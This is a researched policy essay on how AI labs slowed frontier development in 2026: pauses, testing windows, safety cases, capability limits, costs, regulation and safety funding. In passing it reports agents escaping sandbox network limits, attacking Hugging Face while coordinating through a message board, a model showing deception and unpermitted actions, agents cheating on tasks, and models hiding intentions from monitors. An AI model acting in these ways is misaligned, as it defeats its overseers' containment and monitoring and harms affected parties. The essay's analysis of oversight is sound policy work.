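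Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep the risks of its models acceptably low. The February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) openly dropped this because of what the company calls a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

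The old promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic could therefore relax strict protections if its rivals were careless, whereas under the new policy it starts from weaker requirements for future models and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

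The new policy includes three promises about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead first |
| All its close competitors have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

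Anthropic does not promise to delay if a close competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to race is strongest. Its promises to delay cover only models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams, so they do not apply to an agent that only handles a shop's refunds. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy still has an appendix on competitors.

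Anthropic changed its policy before a careless rival forced it to. It said in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It had other reasons for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had become more dangerous, because it would then have to add expensive protections or even pause. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also says the highest security standards are not yet achievable.

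In an article on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have been a convincing warning to governments. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They point out that it kept all its existing protections. They argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticises the company for giving up hard commitments but respects it for saying so.

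### Companies that waited

Companies sometimes delay a release even when waiting puts them at a commercial disadvantage. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that, just before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. The delay gave OpenAI the chance to start one, but Anthropic still became one of the industry's leaders.

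The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that Anthropic announced Mythos in 2026 but kept it from the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. Anthropic lost part of its lead as a result, according to Amodei. OpenAI also gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra when internal tests went badly.

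The 2026 cases involve leading companies, which could more easily wait, so they are a poor guide to what a company struggling to catch up would do. Some delays also have little to do with rivals. OpenAI's training pauses that year followed accidents, for example, and any company may postpone a product because it doesn't work well enough.

Competition can also reward safety. Amodei (2023) told the US Senate in July 2023 that he hoped Claude 2 would contribute to a "race to the top" on safety. He later based this idea partly on what recruits tell Anthropic's rivals. But Mowshowitz points out that people who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so rivals may overestimate how much candidates care about safety.

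The spread of safety frameworks is stronger evidence because anyone can check it. Williams and Freund report that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023. The frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that two of its new reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced how OpenAI chooses which risks to track.

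Companies also copied the promise to stop. Meta wrote in 2025 that it would halt development if it could not reduce a critical risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders quoted that pledge in 2026 when he asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause. But such a promise is much easier to publish than to keep, and companies can copy a weaker policy as easily as a stronger one. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's 2026 change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

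### Vendors under pressure

There is less direct evidence about vendors, since few publish what safety tests they ran, let alone how long the tests took. Perplexity, Opera and OpenAI all released browsers with built-in agents between July and October 2025. That timing is consistent with a race, but it could also be because the underlying models became good enough at about the same time.

Vendors have a particular reason to hurry because their competitors can often buy the same AI model, which makes it hard to stay ahead through better technology. In Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model, teams take the fewest precautions when capability hardly matters. Whenever a laboratory releases a new AI model, a vendor also has to decide whether to repeat its tests, knowing that a competitor may switch to the new model the same day.

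Customers can counter the pressure to release early by demanding safety, though mainly the kinds they can check, such as whether a vendor has a security certificate. If customers started asking for error rates, vendors would have a commercial reason to measure them. Rivals can help too, as Brave did when it exposed weaknesses in Perplexity's browser.

### Governments and outside testers

Companies often cite China as a reason not to slow down, but Hammond thinks they feel more trapped by one another than by China. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states. Mowshowitz reports that even he argued in November that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Rivalry with China is therefore a better argument against stopping for years than against testing a model for another three weeks.

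Governments could reduce the pressure to release early by making every company wait for the same tests, so that none would fall behind its competitors by waiting. The United States has part of such a system. In 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024 and renegotiated them. By then the Center had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

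These agreements are voluntary, and the Center has no permanent basis in law. Its tests focus on hacking and biological and chemical weapons, so a model could do well in them and still be an unreliable agent. The Center was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute has about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, and it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing that April.

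The Institute does not always get to test models before release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the Institute test it first, although American testers had seen it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* reports that this was the first time the Institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that the Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

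On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official defended the policy, saying "they're American companies". Neither company had confirmed the request to ITPro when it published its article.

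If Politico is right, the British testers were shut out because a government wanted to test the model first, rather than because a laboratory was rushing to release it. The effect on safety could be similar, since if a company keeps its release date, every day that American officials spend on a model leaves less time for anyone else to test it.

In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not name the others. Asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

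## What slowing deployment would involve and cost

A company can slow deployment by keeping a finished model from customers, restricting what the model may do, stopping its own staff from using it, or delaying its training. Governments can make every company do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic tried most of these measures in 2026, usually for a few weeks and on terms they set themselves.

### Holding back a release

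A developer can keep a finished model off the market or offer it to a small group first. Outsiders can easily check this by seeing whether the product is on sale. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public between February and June 2026, and OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

A company that cancels a release can lose less than it seems to, because it keeps the underlying model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to train its base model further and use it in later GPT-6 models, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes.

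The main weakness of delaying public release is that the company can keep using the model itself. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release without also delaying development and internal use. If the company delays only the release, the model can help build its successor before customers have access to it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that someone could also steal a powerful model that nobody is using.

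### Limiting what an agent may do

A company can release an agent on time but limit its permissions. A vendor might sell an email agent that can only draft replies, then let it send them after some months of good results. The customer can check such a limit by asking the agent to do something forbidden.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives some idea of the cost of strictly limiting a laboratory's own research. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then built a narrower and safer way to run code, and assessed each job before letting it resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new standards caused significant costs and delays to frontier research.

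OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. With a fixed number of chips, a company would have to do about 17% less of that work. But OpenAI's own research found in 2025 that a model with information about the monitoring can learn to conceal its intentions when it writes out its reasoning, a limit noted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*.

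Limits on single actions work badly for agents that run for days, as OpenAI learned from its long-running model. A customer who approves each step may also struggle to tell where the task is heading.

### Testing before use

A minimum testing period guarantees evaluators some time with a model before anyone relies on it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general AI models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most large-scale risks, according to the blogger miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025, and spent about three of those weeks on active evaluation. METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 took 10 business days.

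More testing time gives better evidence about rare failures, but only up to a point. If each run takes 16 hours, a company running 1,000 copies of an agent at once could complete about 42,000 runs in 20 business days, which is usually 28 calendar days. If no run ended in disaster, the company could say with 95% confidence that the disaster rate was below about 1 in 14,000. With five days of testing, it could only say that the rate was below about 1 in 2,300.

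Most of these periods end at public release, when the company's staff may already have used the model for months. METR argued in 2025 for testing earlier and forecasting a model's abilities before training it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally.

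A company could comply with a minimum testing period but learn little from it if it gave evaluators poor access or changed the model afterwards. Testing can also cause harm, as it did in the Hugging Face attack, so a rule that requires more tests should require good containment too.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it keeps each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next.

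The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, had suggested a much longer wait in *How to pace the US frontier*. A company could use a model for AI research only after a minimum period had passed since the end of training, with nine months as a first guess. The public would then usually get a model before the company used it for research, which reverses the normal order. The wait would also delay any chance for a dangerous model to sabotage research or shape its successor.

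Whoever enforces the rule has to decide which work it covers. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and the programmer who writes Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what qualifies. Many projects are both safety work and ordinary research. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project thinks outside auditors could learn to classify the work, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

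Anthropic calls its two-week rule an experiment and says it may lengthen the wait. Two weeks keeps a model from going straight into work on the next one, but leaves little time to study it. METR's five tests of Opus 5.5 would have taken up the whole period.

### Safety cases before training

Altman said in September that OpenAI now prepares a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run it expects to make a model much more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The run can start only when the company accepts the safety case, so how long it is delayed depends on the evidence.

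*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and defines a safety case as an argument about a system "in a given context". An argument that it is safe to train a model in a sandbox therefore does not cover selling it to customers.

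The guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September divide the argument into three parts:

- **Alignment.** Training should not reward cheating. The company checks its training tasks for loopholes, penalises models that exploit them, and tracks whether models recognise tests.
- **Containment.** The model should not be able to get out. The company has versions of the model from the same training run attack the sandbox and then closes the gaps they find.
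- **Monitoring.** Someone should notice if the other two fail. The company watches the agents live, stores their records where nobody can alter them, and pauses the run automatically when a serious alert comes in.

If OpenAI had written such a case for its July tests, it would have had to explain why it was not running the monitors it already had, and defend giving agents tasks that no model had ever solved. But it would probably have claimed, wrongly, that the agents could not reach the internet, because nobody yet knew about the software flaw that let them do so.

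OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment. The company writes and judges its own safety cases, although an internal advisory group may review the decision and a board committee may oversee it.

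One option from the AI Futures Project is to have several independent assessors estimate the risk of a catastrophe at each company over a coming period, with the government setting a maximum. In the group's example, AI would have a 75% chance of taking over irreversibly if companies went at full speed, and the rule would cut this to about 40%. That is roughly 1% per company per month, which the group admits is enormous by the standards of aviation. The group considers this approach the best option if done well, but also the easiest to corrupt, because companies would press assessors for low estimates and nobody could prove that an estimate was biased.

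### Limits on capability

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs strong safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development (OpenAI, 2025). On 7 August 2026, the company decided that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for hacking. It paused some of the model's development (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*). The model already existed by then, so the Critical threshold could only limit what the company did with it next.

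Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an earlier check on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Log-perplexity is −ln p, where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each actual next token in a text, so better models have lower scores. OpenAI published its models' scores on internal company code that the models had not seen in training.

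| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI reports at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.80 | 45% | Below this level, models gained transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model began solving open mathematical problems |
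| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | OpenAI expects further abilities but does not know what they will be |

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to pass the first limit until they could understand and monitor models well enough, for example by finding a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The figures come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The percentages assume natural logarithms.

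It is hard to know where to set the limit. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities. A small change in score can matter a great deal, since all the progress from GPT-3.5 to solving open problems in mathematics took place between scores of 0.99 and 0.76.

Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes an agent capable, because it measures pre-training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Reasoning models and the first mass-market agents appeared in those years. A laboratory could stop just short of a perplexity limit and keep making its model more capable through post-training.

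Scores from different companies are not yet comparable either, because the companies split text into tokens differently and use different data. They would need a common test text, and someone would have to keep it secret so that nobody trained on it. The AI Futures Project would instead combine many tests into one score, as Epoch AI does, and let auditors run private tests on unreleased models. When The Vanguard USA reported Pachocki's proposal, no other developer had publicly agreed to it.

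### How companies slowed down in 2026

| Measure | Length | Trigger | What it left out | Cost the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld Mythos | February to June | Fear that it could break into computer networks | Use by Anthropic and chosen testers | A significant part of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August. Its largest planned run stayed on hold | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Significant costs and delays to research |
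| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September, with no length given | An agent got past internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot | Less capable models | A "real competitive cost", with no figure |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for that version | Tests showed deception and actions without permission | Further training of the same base model | None given |
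| Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | None, as a precaution | Products already on sale | "Very substantial", according to Amodei |
| Anthropic adopted a waiting period | 14 days for each frontier model | Concern about AI that improves itself | Safety, alignment and security work | None given |

Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It planned to resume releases once it could better detect misuse.

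OpenAI spent its August pause isolating the code its models run, tightening network restrictions and attacking its own research systems to find weaknesses. It moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first. Anthropic used its delay to build restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, replace software from outside suppliers, and improve the data and tasks it trains on. It moved staff to security work and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. The number does not show how serious they were. But Amodei says AI tools are finding flaws on this scale throughout the industry, so companies that did not stop probably have many left to fix.

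Outsiders have to take the training delays on trust. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's delay lasts until the company is satisfied, by a standard the company sets itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called such changes a good first step in Fortune (2026). He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions, and thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent incidents.

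A resident auditor could check some of these claims. Pre-training takes many chips, and someone with an employee's access to the company's systems could see what the chips were being used for. It would be harder to check that nobody had asked a new model for help with an experiment during its 14 days.

### What a delay costs

If a model's time horizon doubles every T days, a company that stops completely for t days ends up with a time horizon 2^(t/T) times shorter than it would otherwise have had. The table uses METR's recent estimate of four months for the doubling time and its older estimate of seven months.

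| Delay | Forgone if horizons double every four months | Forgone if they double every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Six weeks | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| 60 days | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| 90 days | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| Nine months | 4.76 | 2.44 |

Suppose a laboratory's best model can handle 16-hour tasks, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months. If the laboratory stops for 14 days, it forgoes an increase to about 17 hours. If it stops for 90 days, it forgoes an increase to almost 27 hours.

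Amodei says that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stopped alone for 90 days could therefore lose a typical lead, and a six-week stop would erase about half of a three-month lead. If every laboratory stopped for the same period, the gaps between them would stay the same.

A waiting period slows research less than these figures suggest, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 10% faster, a 90-day wait loses about 8 days of progress, or a factor of 1.05. If it would double their speed, the wait loses 45 days, or a factor of 1.29. The rule therefore slows a company most when AI is speeding up its research most. The AI Futures Project likes the rule partly because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect little delay.

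A company may also make up some of the lost time. During a pause it can prepare training data, improve its methods and buy more chips, and then advance faster when the pause ends. That makes the pause less of a setback for the company but also less useful for safety, since safety researchers could face a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

Time horizons also don't measure what users lose from a delay. If a new agent would save a million people ten minutes a day compared with the old one, a 90-day delay would lose them 15 million hours, worth $450 million at $30 an hour. The delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $200 billion disaster by at least a quarter of a percentage point. If it only moved the same tests to a later date, users would lose that time with no reduction in risk. Delaying an agent that helped doctors treat patients would also harm people's health, which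 is harder to value in dollars.

Investors did not seem to think Anthropic's delay was costly. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, WSOC-TV reports, although index funds were also buying that day. A short delay may cost a leading company little money, even when the company loses part of its technical lead.

### Whether rivals and China would carry on

According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic waited, and says the last of them ranks first on one index of coding agents. The usual objection to slowing alone is that competitors will keep releasing models. A proposal that Fudan University summarises would address this by having well-resourced laboratories in several countries pause together, subject to verification.

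Critics of the employees' July letter asked why an industry that wanted to slow down needed the US government to make it do so, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The pauses of 2026 show that a company can stop voluntarily for some weeks, but not that it could stop for nine months, during which a rival's models could become almost five times as capable by METR's measure.

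China is a separate problem, because American law cannot make Chinese companies wait. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most. The AI Futures Project puts it at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese progress would also slow somewhat, because Chinese developers learn much from American models and methods. The group concludes that the United States could gain up to about a year of extra time by slowing down on its own, and could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

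Security may matter more than speed for keeping a lead over China. The AI Futures Project thinks American laboratories are far from able to keep out government hackers. If so, China may steal the model that a laboratory races to build, and a laboratory that slows down to improve its security could end up with a larger lead. This argument supports a pause like Anthropic's, which the company used partly to protect its models, more than it supports a pause in which security stays the same.

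### Audits, licences and a limit on computing

The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, so they could keep earning money but couldn't train anything new. A milder version would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

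Companies could try to pass off ordinary research as safety research. The group would discourage this by making them publish the results and most of the code, so rivals would get any advance for free. It suggests starting with only 5% for safety while the government learns whether the rule works. Its members disagree about whether strict limits should begin now or only when AI can replace a company's programmers. Their median forecasts for when that will happen fall between 2027 and 2030.

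Amodei prefers licensed inspectors. In June 2026 he called for mandatory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for an agency that could block or withdraw a model. He based the proposal on American aviation regulation, according to The Decoder. By November his plan also covered internal use and training, and included evaluators who work inside the companies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls for proof of safeguards at each capability threshold. But in a separate plan for international standards, the company stressed that the standards would not automatically create licences or mandatory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

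An audit achieves little if the company can set the standards it is judged by. Mowshowitz supports audits but doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy.

Le Pogam, the start-up founder who fears that large companies would write the rules, also complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who could switch it off. An official would find it hard to use a computing limit against a company he disliked, because the limit applies equally to every frontier company. A rule that depends on his judgement of risk would give him much more room to do so. Neither approach fully resolves the worry that regulation would entrench large companies. A start-up that builds on someone else's model could stay exempt,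 but one that tried to train a frontier model would face the full cost of compliance with far less revenue.

### What the law already allows

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and Article 93 lets the European Commission ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The rules apply less clearly before release. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how it meets European and Californian requirements. The framework covers models the company has released, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

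American state laws on AI mostly require disclosure. Several make companies publish their safety practices, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that this is no longer enough. A state official who read an alarming report under such a law might not have the power to stop the system's release.

President Trump's executive order on AI did not make testing mandatory, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the order to go further. But the government can already delay some releases. According to AI Futures Notes, it used export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to delay Anthropic's Claude Fable. These controls apply when a model is about to leave the company, so they don't obviously cover training or internal use.

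Companies could also agree among themselves to slow deployment, though competitors who jointly limit output risk breaking competition law. Altman said in September that laboratories need not wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting safety work. The AI Futures Project believes the government could order companies to slow down with little preparation, but accepts that some of its proposals, including an agency that could compel audits, may need an act of Congress.

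## Would more money and people for safety research close the gap?

Companies could also try to narrow the gap by studying agents faster instead of releasing them more slowly. If agents are poorly understood because too few people study them, paying for more researchers should help. Customers would not have to wait for new products, and no company would need an agreement with its rivals or with China. Jensen Huang of Nvidia says "we must accelerate discovery at the frontier of AI safety", according to ITWeb.

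Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also want more public and private money for this research. Their *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 people from 13 countries helped prepare, warns that investment in AI's capabilities still outpaces work on its safety. They leave policy questions aside, so they don't offer research as a substitute for slowing down.

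### How much goes to AI safety now

Grants are the easiest part of safety research funding to count. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 11 philanthropic funders, and its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026. The table shows the five largest funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
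| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

These numbers are rough. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, covers only the grants it made public. The 2026 figure for Longview assumes it will move as much money in the second half of the year as in the first. Some money may appear twice, because funders give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, also pays for work on biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. The bulletin does not show how much of any funder's money goes to research on agents.

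The total also leaves out the laboratories' own safety budgets and government money, such as the UK AI Security Institute's £360 million.

The number of people is small too. By one count, 115 organisations had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff working on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. An earlier estimate for 2022 was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. The organisations in the 2025 count were found partly with an AI research tool, and their staff numbers were estimated from their websites. The count missed Chinese groups and academics who study safety without calling it that, and it included some people who work mainly on other things.

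About 150 of the technical researchers belonged to groups in the categories closest to agents, such as evaluations, security, and controlling models that might misbehave. This is only a rough guide to how many people work on agent safety, because evaluators also test chatbots and researchers in other categories also study agents.

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. That share excludes research that laboratories don't publish. The computing power used for safety research is even harder to measure, because laboratories seldom explain how they divide theirs. One of the few public figures is Nvidia's pledge to give British safety researchers computing capacity worth an average of $50 million a year for five years (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety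 Research*).

Any total for safety funding depends heavily on what counts as safety. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, has raised $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). The company intends to make AI more capable while keeping safety ahead. If all of its money counted as safety funding, it would be more than four times the grants expected for 2026.

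### How much would be enough

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They based that share on a judgement about priorities and did not calculate it from the cost of particular projects.

If a company now spends 5% of a fixed research budget on safety, raising that share to a third would cut spending on its other research by about 30%. That would slow the other work, so unless the money is new, investing in safety and slowing down partly overlap.

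The industry has plenty of money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. One per cent of that is about $7 billion, roughly four times the grants expected that year. But capital spending pays mostly for buildings, chips and other equipment, so it is not a research budget and the one-third proposal does not apply to it. The comparison is more useful for computing power, because a company that builds data centres could reserve 1% of the new capacity for safety researchers without hiring anyone.

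In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the danger instead of the budget, and treats protection against AI like any other spending that saves lives. Economists look at choices such as how much extra pay people want for dangerous work, and use them to estimate how much people value a small reduction in their risk of death. In the United States, the estimates come to roughly $10 million for each death avoided.

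The basic reasoning fits in one line. Let V be that value, x the spending per person, and δ(x) each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. Another dollar per person is worth spending as long as

−δ′(x) × V > 1

The term −δ′(x) is how much that dollar lowers the risk. If V is $10 million, the dollar has to lower the risk by more than one in ten million to be worth spending. Spending 1% of American output, about $900 per person, would pay for itself if it lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.009 percentage points.

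Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of national output a year can be justified even if people place no value on future generations. In the United States that would be about $300 billion. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country in effect gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

How much to spend on safety research depends on how large the risk is and how much the spending would reduce it, and nobody knows either number. If research could not lower the risk at all, the right amount to spend would be zero, however great the danger. Jones's model gives a strong reason to spend far more if the research works, but it can't establish that the research would work. The model also deals with catastrophes that could kill everyone, so it gives little guidance on how much to spend on preventing smaller failures, such as agents deleting databases.

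### What the money could buy for agents

The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, lists the research that its contributors consider most urgent. Much of the research on agents involves testing whole systems. An agent's results can change with its harness, tools and memory, so the paper calls for evaluators to record the exact version of the system, its environment, and the methods they used to bring out its behaviour. Someone could then repeat the test after a vendor changed one part.

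The cost of such tests is fairly predictable. If we assume each run costs $100, the 300,000 clean runs needed to support a disaster rate below 1 in 100,000 would cost $30 million. A large laboratory could afford that for its main product, but most vendors could not.

Another priority is secure facilities for outside evaluators. Laboratories don't want their models to leak, and evaluators don't want laboratories to train models on their tests. A well-designed facility could let evaluators test a model without direct access to its parameters (the numbers set during training) and without revealing the tests to the laboratory. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that methods for building such facilities exist but that laboratories have not put all of them into practice.

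Monitoring needs research as well as equipment. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's newer monitors examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces, then pass possible problems to other AI systems that review the whole sequence of actions. People who rely on these systems need to know when they are wrong. The Singapore Consensus includes research on how to check AI that oversees other AI, because staff may struggle to understand automated oversight.

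The science is less advanced for groups of agents. A companion report to the Consensus sets out ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege and the ability to interrupt them. Practical tools already exist for some of these principles, but researchers are still working out how to apply others when several agents interact or when an agent combines parts from different companies. More money could pay for tests in which agents try to mislead or recruit one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves through an improvised message board, which testing one agent at a time would have missed.

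Researchers also want ways to identify agents online, so that a website could trace an action to the agent responsible. Many companies would have to agree on how to do this, so a larger budget at a single laboratory would not be enough.

### Where staff and money went in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quickly moved engineers to work on securing its systems. Greg Brockman said the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects to do this and that AI models helped with the work, according to Business Today. Anthropic reassigned 150 engineers in 2026, equal to a quarter of all the technical safety researchers in the 2025 count, although the two groups may have quite different skills.

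Much of the work that followed was security repair. OpenAI isolated code and removed access that staff and software didn't need, but it also studied why impossible tasks had led agents to cheat. Closing a gap in a sandbox protects only against that gap, whereas researchers who learn why agents look for gaps may be able to train later models not to.

The shift in staff also came with a slowdown. OpenAI explains in *Pacing our model development* that it slowed some of its most advanced training runs to speed up work on safeguards, while other research and its products continued. Engineers who are rebuilding training systems cannot easily run the largest training jobs on them at the same time. New grants to outsiders don't cause this slowdown, but outsiders cannot repair a laboratory's systems.

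Large pledges can also sound more like research funding than they are. In September 2026 OpenAI pledged $1 billion for cyberdefence. According to The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026), the pledge consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's own security tools. This may help hospitals or banks find weaknesses in their software, and may also win OpenAI customers, but it does not fund research into how often agents fail.

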